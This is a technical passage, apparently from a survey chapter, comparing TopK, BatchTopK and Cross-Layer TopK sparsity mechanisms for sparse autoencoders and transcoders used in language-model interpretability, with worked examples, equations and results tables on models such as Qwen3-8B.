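The loss has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the kept values the way L1 does. TopK also needs no straight-through estimator, because it has no threshold to train. Gao and colleagues point out that, without the encoder's bias, a TopK network is a JumpReLU network whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k features pass. In the two-token example with k = 2, this threshold can be from 0.3 up to 0.6 on token A, and from 1.5 up to 3.0 on token B.

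However, the gradient contains no information about whether a different set of features would have given a lower error. TopK relies on the largest values being the right ones to keep. They are if the decoder vectors are orthogonal and have unit length. Makhzani and Frey proved a result for overlapping vectors, in a network that uses the same unit vectors for encoding and decoding. Suppose an input is a sum of k of these vectors with positive coefficients between z_min and z_max, and the largest dot product between any two vectors in the dictionary is μ. The k largest pre-activations then identify the right features if

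$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2\,z_{\max}}$$

With k = 32 and coefficients between 1 and 5, the theorem applies only if μ is below about 0.003. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.04, so the theorem does not apply to a realistic dictionary. A transcoder can still do well, since its separate encoder can learn to correct for some of the overlap.

The length of the decoder vectors also matters, because TopK compares the features' pre-activations without accounting for it. Suppose feature 3 on token B has a pre-activation of 4.5 instead of 1.5 and a decoder vector a third of its original length. Its contribution to the output is the same, but TopK with k = 2 now keeps it instead of feature 2, and the error on token B rises from 2.78 to 9.53. This may be why Gao and colleagues found that unit-length decoder vectors slightly improved their TopK SAEs, even though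 there was no sparsity penalty that training could reduce by lengthening the decoder vectors.

### The same count for every token

TopK gives every token k features, however simple or complex the token is. With k = 2, it keeps 5.0 and 0.6 on token A, and 4.0 and 3.0 on token B. It drops the 1.5 on token B, which would have reduced the error by 2.25, and keeps the 0.6 on token A, which reduces it by only 0.36. The total error is 2.88, compared with 0.99 for the L0 penalty, which also kept four features. L1 chose the best four features but made their values too small, so its error was similar to TopK's, at 2.95.

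| k | Active features on both tokens | Error with TopK | Lowest possible error with as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.24 | 12.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The two tokens in the example differ sharply in how many features they need, so the example probably exaggerates the harm done by a fixed count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU SAEs at most slightly better than TopK SAEs at the same L0. Gao and colleagues nevertheless list the fixed count as a limitation of their method and say it would be better to constrain the average number of features. BatchTopK does this.

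Other researchers have tried to choose k separately for each token in SAEs. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), a linear probe estimates how complex the text is, and a formula converts that estimate into k. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) also selects k dynamically. If TopK used one feature for token A and three for token B, it would reach the lowest possible error of 0.99.

### Dead features and the auxiliary loss

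A feature outside the top k on every token gets no gradient, so training can't improve it and bring it back in. A penalty can make this worse by pushing the feature's activations towards zero with no reconstruction gradient to oppose it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) therefore applies the regularisers it adds to TopK SAEs only to features selected at least once in the batch.

Makhzani and Frey saw dead units when they trained on images of digits with k = 15. Early in training, the network assigned individual units to groups of similar images. The same units then kept being selected, while the others stopped learning. To solve this, they started with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of being active, and lowered k to 15 over the first half of training. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and colleagues work, used a similar schedule for TopK skip transcoders on the small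 model SmolLM2 135M, in which k started at four times the input dimension and fell to its final value over the first four fifths of training.

Gao and colleagues kept k fixed and used two other remedies for dead features. Without them, up to 90% of the features in their SAEs died. One was to initialize each feature's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. That makes sense for an SAE, which reads and writes the same vector, but there is no obvious reason for a transcoder feature to write the direction it detects.

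The other remedy was an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which carries over to transcoders directly. It asks the dead features to predict whatever the active ones have missed. Let e = y − ŷ be the remaining error on a token, and let D be the set of the k_aux dead features with the largest pre-activations. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i\, d_i$$

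Gao and colleagues typically count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and set α to 1/32 and k_aux to about half the input dimension. In a dictionary with 131,072 features and a k of 32, an average feature fires about 2,400 times in 10 million tokens. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to training compute. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

In the two-token example with k = 2, most of the remaining error on token B is the missing 1.5 in the direction of feature 3. The auxiliary loss would train a dead feature to detect and write that direction. The feature would still be inactive on token B, where 4.0 and 3.0 are the two largest values, but it would become active on any token where its own value was in the top two. The pre-activation loss of Conerly and colleagues is less targeted, because it raises the pre-activations of inactive features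 whether or not they would reduce the error.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compare the two losses for transcoders in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They found that TopK needed less tuning than JumpReLU or ReLU but tended to produce many dead features, which either loss could reduce. They warn that the pre-activation loss can make a transcoder look better than it is by keeping alive features that contribute little.

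The auxiliary loss is now common in TopK transcoder training. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used it to train a transcoder for each targeted MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 features, k = 128 and the same α of 1/32. Zhuo and colleagues adapted the loss to CLTs.

The auxiliary loss doesn't always revive dead features quickly, though. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on a weather-forecasting model, using an auxiliary loss. SAEs with a lower k took much longer to revive their dead features, especially when the dictionary was large, and some of the sparsest never revived all of them. The same difficulty seems likely in transcoders, because a smaller k lets fewer features be active on each input, which makes it harder for a dead feature to become active again.

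### Overfitting to k

Gao and colleagues tested whether k can be changed after a TopK SAE is trained, which would let researchers train one network and adjust k for each task. Reconstruction kept improving as k rose slightly above its training value, then became substantially worse. The effect on the language model's loss was milder. Makhzani and Frey had already found that keeping slightly more units at test time than in training slightly improved image classification.

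A possible explanation is that features outside the top k on a token get no gradient there. If k is 32 during training, nothing corrects the value of the feature that ranks 50th on a token, so it may be far too large, or positive when the feature's concept is absent. Raising k to 128 at test time adds 96 such values to the reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues solved the problem by computing the reconstruction error twice, with k features and with 4k, and adding the two:

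$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With this loss, called Multi-TopK, adding features at test time no longer made reconstruction worse, but reconstruction at the original k was slightly worse than with ordinary TopK.

Multi-TopK also makes it easier to replace the fixed count with a fixed threshold after training, so that complex tokens can use more features. In SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, a threshold worked about as well as TopK at all sparsity levels, but in SAEs trained with ordinary TopK, it worked as well only when it kept fewer features on average than the training k.

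*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses both extra losses in transcoders for image generators, with Gao and colleagues' weights of 1/8 and 1/32. It counts a feature as dead only if the feature no longer appears in the top 4k. This makes sense because a feature ranked between k and 4k still receives a gradient from the second term of Multi-TopK.

### The skip connection

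Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder to address a limitation that follows from using few active features. While the set S of active features stays the same, a transcoder is a linear function of its input, and the matrix of that function is

$$\sum_{i \in S} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where e_i is the encoder direction of feature i. This matrix has a rank of at most k. On a given token, then, a transcoder with k = 32 responds to small changes in at most 32 independent directions, while Pythia 160M's residual stream has 768. Paulo and colleagues note that a ReLU MLP layer is also linear within each region of its input space, but that the matrix there has a relatively high rank.

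A skip transcoder adds a skip connection, the matrix W_skip, as some of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders later did:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

In a transcoder with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, W_skip adds about 1% to the number of parameters. Paulo and colleagues initialize W_skip and the decoder to zero and b_dec to the average MLP output. The transcoder therefore starts training by outputting that average for every input, which gives an FVU of about 1.

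The matrix acts on every token, but L0 doesn't include it. A skip transcoder and a plain transcoder with the same k therefore have the same L0, but the skip transcoder also has a component that isn't made of readable features. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of this matrix to future work.

A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a more useful attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip transcoders had lower error on GPT-2 but did not achieve better replacement scores.

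### SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders compared

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia 160M, they also trained transcoders without a skip connection. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP output. They trained each one on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile (Pythia's training data) for the Pythia models and from the web collection RedPajama v2 for Llama and Gemma. They set k to 32, 64 or 128 and used dictionaries of between 32,768 and 131,072 features. The training loss was squared error alone, without an auxiliary loss for dead features.

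A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 text excerpts that activated it. Interpretability was then measured by how well the same model could use the explanation in two tests. In detection, it judged whether the feature would be active on new excerpts, half of which activated it. In fuzzing, it judged whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The excerpts came from ten levels of activation strength, so the scores also reflect weak activations, which Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test had left out.

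Each cell below gives the results for the SAE, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order. The last column is the percentage increase in the language model's loss when the output of the SAE or transcoder replaces the MLP output.

| Model | Features | k | Detection, % | Fuzzing, % | Loss increase, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
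| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

The skip transcoder has the best scores and the lowest loss in every row. Its interpretability advantage over the SAE is smallest on Gemma 2 2B, at about 4 points, but it also reduces the loss most on that model. The detection and fuzzing scores are averages over 500 features per network, so the differences of 8 to 15 points on the other models are unlikely to come from the choice of features.

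On Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder's features are much easier to explain than the SAE's, but it increases the model's loss more than the SAE does. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that a skip connection fixes this. The loss increase from the plain transcoder grows from 1.23% to 1.46% when k doubles, although more active features should reduce it. This could be a problem with one training run, so the size of the skip connection's benefit at k = 64 is uncertain.

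Some of the gap in interpretability may arise because the SAEs here encode the MLP output, while the transcoders encode the MLP input. In Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test, SAEs and transcoders both encoded the MLP input, and their features were about equally interpretable. If MLP inputs are easier to describe than MLP outputs, a transcoder would score higher even if its training objective gave it no advantage. The two studies also differ in models, training and scoring, so comparing them can't settle the question.

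Paulo and colleagues found smaller differences on other tests. In sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to classify text by properties such as sentiment or language, skip transcoders and SAEs did about equally well, though skip transcoders did slightly better in later layers. Feature absorption was also similar, though the results were noisy. Absorption happens when a specific feature, such as one for the token "lion", stops a general one, such as "starts with L", from firing where it should. The distribution of firing frequencies hardly differed either.

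All the networks in this study used TopK, so its results can be used to compare architectures but don't show whether TopK is better than L1, JumpReLU or any other mechanism. Paulo and colleagues chose TopK because of Gao and colleagues' results on SAEs, where it reconstructed better than L1 at the same L0 and its advantage grew with the number of features. EleutherAI's training library also uses TopK. Its documentation page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, calls TopK a strict improvement on L1 and gives this as the reason for not supporting L1, so comparing the two on transcoders requires other code.

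TopK made architectures easier to compare. An SAE and a skip transcoder with k = 32 have the same L0 by construction, so Paulo and colleagues didn't have to search for matching values of λ or interpolate between runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept L0 fixed this way, holding k at 64 while increasing the number of features from 32,000 to a million.

### Decoding with a fixed count

TopK also speeds up training on large dictionaries, because a program can look up the k active decoder vectors instead of multiplying by the whole decoder matrix. With 524,288 features and k = 128, this takes 4,096 times fewer multiplications.

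The actual gain in speed is smaller, because fetching the vectors from memory takes longer than adding them. In a full matrix multiplication, the hardware can fetch a decoder vector once and use it for many tokens, but a sparse lookup has to fetch it again for each token that needs it. Lindsey and colleagues timed several implementations of the lookup for about a million tokens, with the dictionary just described and an output of 2,048 dimensions. At two bytes per number, the lookup has to fetch about 550 gigabytes of decoder vectors.

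| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, COO format | 8.35 s | – |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 s | – |
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI's GPU code | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's xformers code | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

In the forward pass, OpenAI's and Meta's programs reach about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so better code could hardly make it faster. The backward pass has more room for improvement, since OpenAI's code takes twice as long as Meta's.

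A fixed count makes the data easy to store. With k = 2, the two-token example needs two tables, one for the active features and one for their values, each with two rows and two columns. The L0 penalty keeps one feature on token A and three on token B, so its tables need three columns, each with two empty cells in total. JumpReLU and BatchTopK can use padded tables like these or the CSR format. Lindsey and colleagues recommend CSR for most purposes because it allows rows of different lengths. Its forward pass takes only 0.03 seconds longer than the fastest code's, so a varying count needn't be much slower.

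A fixed count helps more when the dictionary is spread over several GPUs. The GPUs can exchange just the indices and values of the active features, and with TopK the size of each message is known in advance. But finding the k largest values takes time. On four GPUs, with 524,288 features and k = 64, EleutherAI's code reached 47.8% of its theoretical speed, and a faster selection routine raised this to 53.8%.

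Google DeepMind's version divides the features among the chips and takes the same number from each chip's share, so it doesn't have to search the whole dictionary. The search within each share is approximate and may miss some of the largest values. Features on different chips no longer compete, which changes the mechanism slightly. The DeepMind researchers hadn't yet determined whether the effect on their CLTs was large enough to matter.

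Once decoding is sparse, the encoder accounts for most of the computation. TopK must compute every pre-activation to find the largest ones, so the encoder's forward pass still needs the full matrix. Gao and colleagues estimate that this limits the total reduction in computation to a factor of six. A schedule that starts with a large k also removes much of the benefit of sparse decoding early in training, when many features are active.

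EleutherAI tried to reduce the encoder's compute by replacing it with two smaller encoders, so that each feature corresponds to a pair of outputs, one from each encoder. On SmolLM2 135M, the resulting skip transcoders could have up to four times as many features as ordinary ones and still train faster. Their features also scored slightly higher on interpretability. But the largest took longer to train than ordinary TopK skip transcoders and had a higher FVU.

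## BatchTopK and Cross-Layer TopK: the Qwen3-8B experiment

TopK gives every token the same number of features, even when some tokens need more than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole training batch instead. In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k features per token, but a single token can have more or fewer.

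With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps four features across the two tokens in the example: 5.0 on token A and 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5 on token B. Its error is 0.99, the lowest possible with four, compared with 2.88 for TopK.

A limit on the number of features works like an L0 penalty whose coefficient λ is just high enough to enforce the limit. As *Priors in Time* (2025) explains, TopK in effect has a separate λ for each token, while BatchTopK has one λ for the whole batch. To reproduce TopK's choices in the example, λ must be between 0.09 and 0.36 on token A and between 2.25 and 9 on token B. A single λ anywhere between 0.49 and 2.25 reproduces BatchTopK's choices.

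### Why inference needs a threshold

With BatchTopK, a token's active features depend on the rest of the batch. If a batch consists of two copies of token B, each copy gets two features and loses the feature with activation 1.5. This matters little in training, where batches are large and randomly mixed. But a researcher tracing a circuit studies a single prompt, whose features shouldn't depend on what else is in the batch. Within one prompt, a later token could also switch off a feature on an earlier token, although the language model never passes information from later tokens to earlier ones.

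Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in each of a number of batches, and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\min\{a_{i,n}(X) : a_{i,n}(X) > 0\}\Big]$$

Here a_{i,n}(X) is the value of feature i on token n of batch X. The network then uses JumpReLU with threshold θ. In the two-token batch, the smallest kept value is 1.5, and a threshold of 1.5 keeps the same four features.

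The original BatchTopK method uses a single global threshold for all features. Bussmann and colleagues describe it this way, as do Leask and colleagues, a group that includes all three of the method's inventors. Some later work estimates a separate threshold for each feature, and this difference matters for CLTs.

A global threshold can reproduce the training behaviour closely. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the threshold with batch selection for six BatchTopK SAEs on two versions of GPT-2, with k = 32. In all six, the reconstruction error was 0.3% to 0.7% lower with the threshold. In one SAE, it fell from 1.1624 to 1.1546. Slightly more features may have been active with the threshold than with batch selection, but there is no sign that inference has to be worse than training.

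*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which compares BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, argues that a shared cut-off can be too high for some features and too low for others. BatchTopK also has no gradient to adjust the cut-off directly. JumpReLU's per-feature thresholds became more varied as L0 rose, which the paper suggests is one reason JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0.

### The SAE results behind the method

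Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. For a fixed dictionary size, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at every k on both models. With k fixed at 32 on GPT-2, it also did better for most of the dictionary sizes tested.

The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and increased the language model's loss less. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was always lower, but its increase in the model's loss was lower only at k = 16. The JumpReLU SAEs may also have needed more training. Bussmann and colleagues trained them with an L0 penalty and a bandwidth of 0.001 on one billion tokens. Decode Research's manual recommends at least two billion for this kind of training.

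The SAEs did vary the number of features they activated per token. One activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features, but they expected them to be about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

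### Sharing the budget across layers

A CLT has features in every layer, so it can share its budget of active features across layers as well as tokens. The simplest way to use TopK in a CLT is to keep k features in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues call this Per-Layer TopK. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the features of all L layers on one token and keeps the K = L × k with the highest scores. They also tried Cross-Layer BatchTopK, which pools the features of all layers and all tokens in a batch.

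| Method | What shares one budget | Active features on a token |
|---|---|---|
| Per-Layer TopK | One layer on one token | Fixed, with the same number in each layer |
| Cross-Layer TopK | All layers on one token | Fixed in total, but layers can differ |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | All layers on all tokens in a batch | Variable |

The two-token example also applies to layers. Suppose A and B are two layers of a model on the same token, and each feature writes only to its own layer. Then Per-Layer TopK with k = 2 has an error of 2.88, and Cross-Layer TopK with K = 4 has an error of 0.99.

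Lindsey and colleagues had already tried TopK across all layers, as well as BatchTopK, and described the early results as competitive with ordinary TopK. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that similar options existed in earlier work and in open-source libraries, and their contribution is a systematic comparison.

Pooling needs a fair way to rank features from different layers. The score of feature i in layer ℓ is

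$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\; \big\|\,[\,w_i^{\ell\to\ell};\; w_i^{\ell\to\ell+1};\; \dots;\; w_i^{\ell\to L}\,]\,\big\|_2$$

where w_i^{ℓ→ℓ′} is the vector the feature writes to layer ℓ′, and the brackets join these vectors end to end. This is the same scaled activation that appears inside Anthropic's tanh penalty. The score only determines which features to keep. A feature that passes keeps its own value, max(z, 0), and the decoder uses that.

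Ordinary TopK can drop a feature that has a small activation but a long decoder vector, even though the feature contributes a lot to the output. Including the decoder length in the score s prevents this. If decoder vectors are orthogonal and the encoder is exact, removing a feature raises the squared error, summed over all layers, by exactly s², so keeping the features with the highest scores minimizes the error. Real decoder vectors overlap, so the rule is only approximate.

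The score is also higher for features that write to many layers. At the same activation, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 36 layers scores six times as high as one that writes a vector of length 1 to only the last layer. This is reasonable for reducing the total error, but it gives features in early layers an advantage.

### The four CLTs

Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. Each CLT has 32,768 features per layer, about 1.2 million in total. Each training run used 3.2 billion tokens of ordinary text, written-out reasoning and instruction data. The reconstruction loss had levelled off by the end of training.

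The three TopK methods start with a budget of 3,600 features per token, which falls to 360, or ten per layer on average, over the first quarter of training. An auxiliary loss like Gao and colleagues' revives dead features. The JumpReLU CLT instead uses Gemma Scope 2's quadratic penalty with a target of 360. In the table, L0 is the sum over all layers, and a feature counts as dead if it hasn't fired for about 8.2 million tokens.

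| Mechanism | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

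Cross-Layer TopK has the best scores among the CLTs in the form a researcher would use. Only Cross-Layer BatchTopK in training has a lower FVU, and that figure was measured on training batches, while the others were measured on held-out text.

### How much the differences mean

The most reliable comparison is between Cross-Layer TopK and Per-Layer TopK, because they have the same L0 and training settings and differ only in how they select features. Sharing the budget across layers lowers the FVU by 0.57 points, or about 2% of its value.

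To see how much this is worth in features, one can use another result from Zhuo and colleagues. They trained more Cross-Layer TopK CLTs, with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and with k between 5 and 20. With m for the number of features per layer, the FVU followed two power laws:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the dictionary size lowers the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. The two effects can be measured separately because the number of active features is fixed directly. With a sparsity penalty, L0 can change along with the dictionary size, as it did in Anthropic's CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Per-Layer TopK follows the same law for k, it would need about 420 active features per token to match the FVU that Cross-Layer TopK reaches with 360.

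Zhuo and colleagues report one training run for each mechanism, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The six GPT-2 SAEs in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* give a rough idea, since a different random seed changed their reconstruction error by at most 0.4%. If CLTs vary as little, a difference of 2% is probably real. Cross-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer BatchTopK differ by only 0.3% in training, which could easily be chance.

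Sharing the budget across tokens as well as layers therefore seems to have added almost nothing, although it clearly helped the SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues. This may be partly because Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text. These would include the opening marker, where BatchTopK SAEs most clearly saved features. Another possible reason is that a CLT's budget covers 36 layers, and a token that needs few features in one layer may need many in another.

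All these results come from one language model, and the people who ran the comparison also invented the winning method. That overlap matters most for the JumpReLU baseline, which depends more on tuning than the others do. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found that JumpReLU worked best for their CLTs.

### Where the budget goes

Under Per-Layer TopK, some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features in each layer, FVU is about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. It drops to around 25% in the late layers and below 4% in the last one.

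Cross-Layer TopK moves features towards the difficult layers. Most layers from 10 to 22 get 12 to 14 features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, while layer 36 gets only 0.90. In layers 15 to 19, the FVU is 1.3 to 1.6 points lower than with Per-Layer TopK.

Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK, but the last nine worse. The largest gain is 2.0 points, in layer 1, and the largest loss is 2.2 points, in layer 35. The last layers have few features of their own under Cross-Layer TopK. Features from earlier layers also write to them, but don't fully make up for the ones they lose.

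Zhuo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's FVU under Per-Layer TopK and the number of features it gets under Cross-Layer TopK. But they calculate it only for layers 5 to 27, which leaves out the layers that fit the pattern worst. The late layers get fewer features than expected from their FVU, and the early layers get more. Layer 3, for example, is easy to reconstruct but gets 13.8 features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to all later layers with little extra overhead.

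The JumpReLU CLT could also divide its features freely between layers. Its counts peaked in the same layer but varied more, from 1.35 to 28.49. It was still worse than Cross-Layer TopK in every layer.

The peak in the middle may be specific to this model or training setup. Lindsey and colleagues report that in the CLTs Google DeepMind trained, the number of active features generally rose from layer to layer, then fell sharply in the last few. In the JumpReLU CLT for GPT-2 small discussed earlier, the first layer had by far the most. In all three cases, few features are active in the last layers, as expected when earlier features can help reconstruct those layers' outputs.

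### Better graphs or shorter paths?

Zhuo and colleagues computed the graph scores on the same 100 held-out prompts for every CLT. They chose prompts on which Qwen3-8B-Base predicts the next token correctly. To exclude trivial predictions, they also required that the token be uncommon and absent from the prompt, and that the model's loss on it be above 0.2.

Cross-Layer TopK raises the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, which is a large gain for a 2% reduction in FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to better reconstruction. But the replacement score also depends on path length, so a CLT with more early features that write directly to late layers could score higher because its paths are shorter.

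A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose every node draws the same share c of its input from readable nodes, and c equals the completeness score. A path of n steps then has a replacement score of cⁿ. Per-Layer TopK has a completeness score of 0.894 and a replacement score of 0.577, so n ≈ 4.9. Cross-Layer TopK has a completeness score of 0.902, which would give a replacement score of about 0.60 at the same path length. Its measured replacement score is 0.617, which corresponds to about 4.7 steps.

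By this estimate, about two thirds of the gain comes from less error at each step and the rest from slightly shorter paths. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences between nodes. The replacement score also rises when a feature shortens a path by skipping a step that the language model performs, so the score can't establish whether a CLT's circuits are correct.

### Why BatchTopK got worse at inference

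When Zhuo and colleagues replaced batch selection with thresholds, the average number of active features fell from 360 to 289 and the FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. The lower count explains only part of the increase in FVU, because the power law for k predicts an FVU of about 27.8% for a CLT trained to use 289 features. The thresholds must also have removed features that the CLT had learned to rely on.

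Zhuo and colleagues say they followed the original procedure, but they estimated a separate threshold for each feature. For each batch in which a feature fired, they took its smallest activation that survived selection, then averaged these values over 1,000 batches. They explain that this makes the thresholds too high, because features tend to fire in bursts and batches in which a feature doesn't fire contribute nothing to the estimate. The estimate therefore comes from the batches in which the feature was most active, and the bias is worst for rare features.

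The two-token example shows that the method fails even without bursts. The smallest surviving value is 4.0 for feature 1, 3.0 for feature 2 and 1.5 for feature 3, so these become their thresholds. Suppose feature 1 has a value of 3.5 on a new token. Batch selection would keep it, since 3.5 is well above the weakest value that survived, and so would the global threshold of 1.5. But feature 1's own threshold of 4.0 removes it, which adds an error of 12.25.

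The size of the bias depends on how often a feature fires. Suppose a feature passes the batch's cut-off on r tokens in each batch, with values spread evenly above the cut-off. On average, the smallest of these values lies 1/(r + 1) of the way up the range, so using it as a threshold removes that share of the feature's activations. The threshold removes half the activations of a feature that fires once per batch, but only a tenth if the feature fires nine times.

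In this experiment, an average feature fires about 2.5 times in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so it would lose roughly 30% of its activations. Common features lose a smaller share and contribute more to L0, so the observed 20% drop in L0 is unsurprising.

Separate thresholds of this kind also lack the advantage of JumpReLU, which learns where each feature becomes useful. BatchTopK training applies the same cut-off to every feature, so a feature's smallest surviving value is only an estimate of that cut-off, and usually too high.

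There are at least two ways to correct the problem. *Cross-Layer Coding*, the documentation of a library for training CLTs, recommends BatchTopK and also estimates a threshold for each feature, but then adds a calibration step that it calls crucial. In each layer, the code multiplies all the thresholds by one factor, searching for the factor that restores the number of active features from training. According to the documentation, the converted CLT often performs better than it did at the end of training, though it gives no figures. Calibration corrects the total number of active features in each layer, but a rare feature's threshold would still be too high compared with a common one's.

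The other solution, which is closer to the original method, is to use one global threshold for the score, since Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features by score. Dividing that threshold by a feature's joined decoder length would give the exact threshold for its activation. Zhuo and colleagues report neither correction. Their result is good evidence against the way they set thresholds, but it doesn't show that BatchTopK has to lose accuracy at inference. Cross-Layer TopK avoids the problem because its selection on a token depends only on that token.

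### Why JumpReLU stopped at 452

As derived for Gemma Scope 2, the quadratic penalty leaves L0 above its target by an amount that depends on g, the error that one more feature removes:

$$L_0 = L_0^*\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right)$$

Zhuo and colleagues used a target of 360 and a final λ of 5. An L0 of 452 then implies that g was about 5.1. To get within 1% of the target with the same g, λ would have to be about 128, or 25 times as high.

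A much higher λ might also kill many features. Zhuo and colleagues found that this happens when L0 falls too quickly. A rising threshold can shut off a feature before its encoder has adapted. They therefore raised λ gradually over the first quarter of training and tuned it over repeated runs. Even so, 41.2% of the features, nearly half a million, were dead at the end of training.

A lower target would have been a simpler way to make the comparison fair. If g had stayed at 5.1, a target of about 287 would have brought L0 to 360. But g would probably be somewhat higher with fewer active features, so the target would have to be a little lower than that.

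The unequal L0s don't explain JumpReLU's poor reconstruction, because the extra features should have helped it. By the power law, Cross-Layer TopK with 452 active features would have an FVU of about 26.3%, so the gap to JumpReLU would be 5.9 points instead of 5.1.

Dead features explain part of the 5.9-point gap in FVU. If Cross-Layer TopK had only as many live features as the JumpReLU CLT, its FVU with 452 active features would be about 28.5%, according to the power law for dictionary size. That accounts for 2.2 points, assuming the law holds for a dictionary that has lost features during training. The other 3.7 points must come from something else in the JumpReLU training.

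It's also unclear how much JumpReLU itself contributed to the dead features, because the experiment also varied the loss used to revive them. The three TopK CLTs used the auxiliary loss, but the JumpReLU CLT used Conerly and colleagues' pre-activation loss. As printed, that loss gives a dead feature's encoder no gradient, and Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether they used the printed formula or a corrected one.

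This JumpReLU recipe also differs from Anthropic's. Zhuo and colleagues combined Gemma Scope 2's penalty with Anthropic's pre-activation loss and set the bandwidth to 1.0, half the value in the tanh recipe. They show results for only one such combination. Their experiment doesn't show whether a CLT with a tanh penalty would have done better or worse.

### What made training 2.9 times faster

Zhuo and colleagues also report that a training step became 2.9 times faster. The baseline for this comparison was a different way of dividing the CLT among 128 GPUs, not JumpReLU. It gives each GPU a share of the features, with their encoders and decoders. Every GPU then computes a partial reconstruction of all the layers' outputs, and the GPUs have to add these large vectors together.

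The faster version divides the encoder by features and the decoder by output dimensions, so each GPU computes a finished slice of the output without a large sum across GPUs. Every GPU therefore needs a list of the features active on each token. Each GPU selects its own 360 highest-scoring features, which must include any that are in the overall top 360. The GPUs exchange these scores to find the cut-off, then exchange only the features above it.

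| Version | Time per step | Speed-up |
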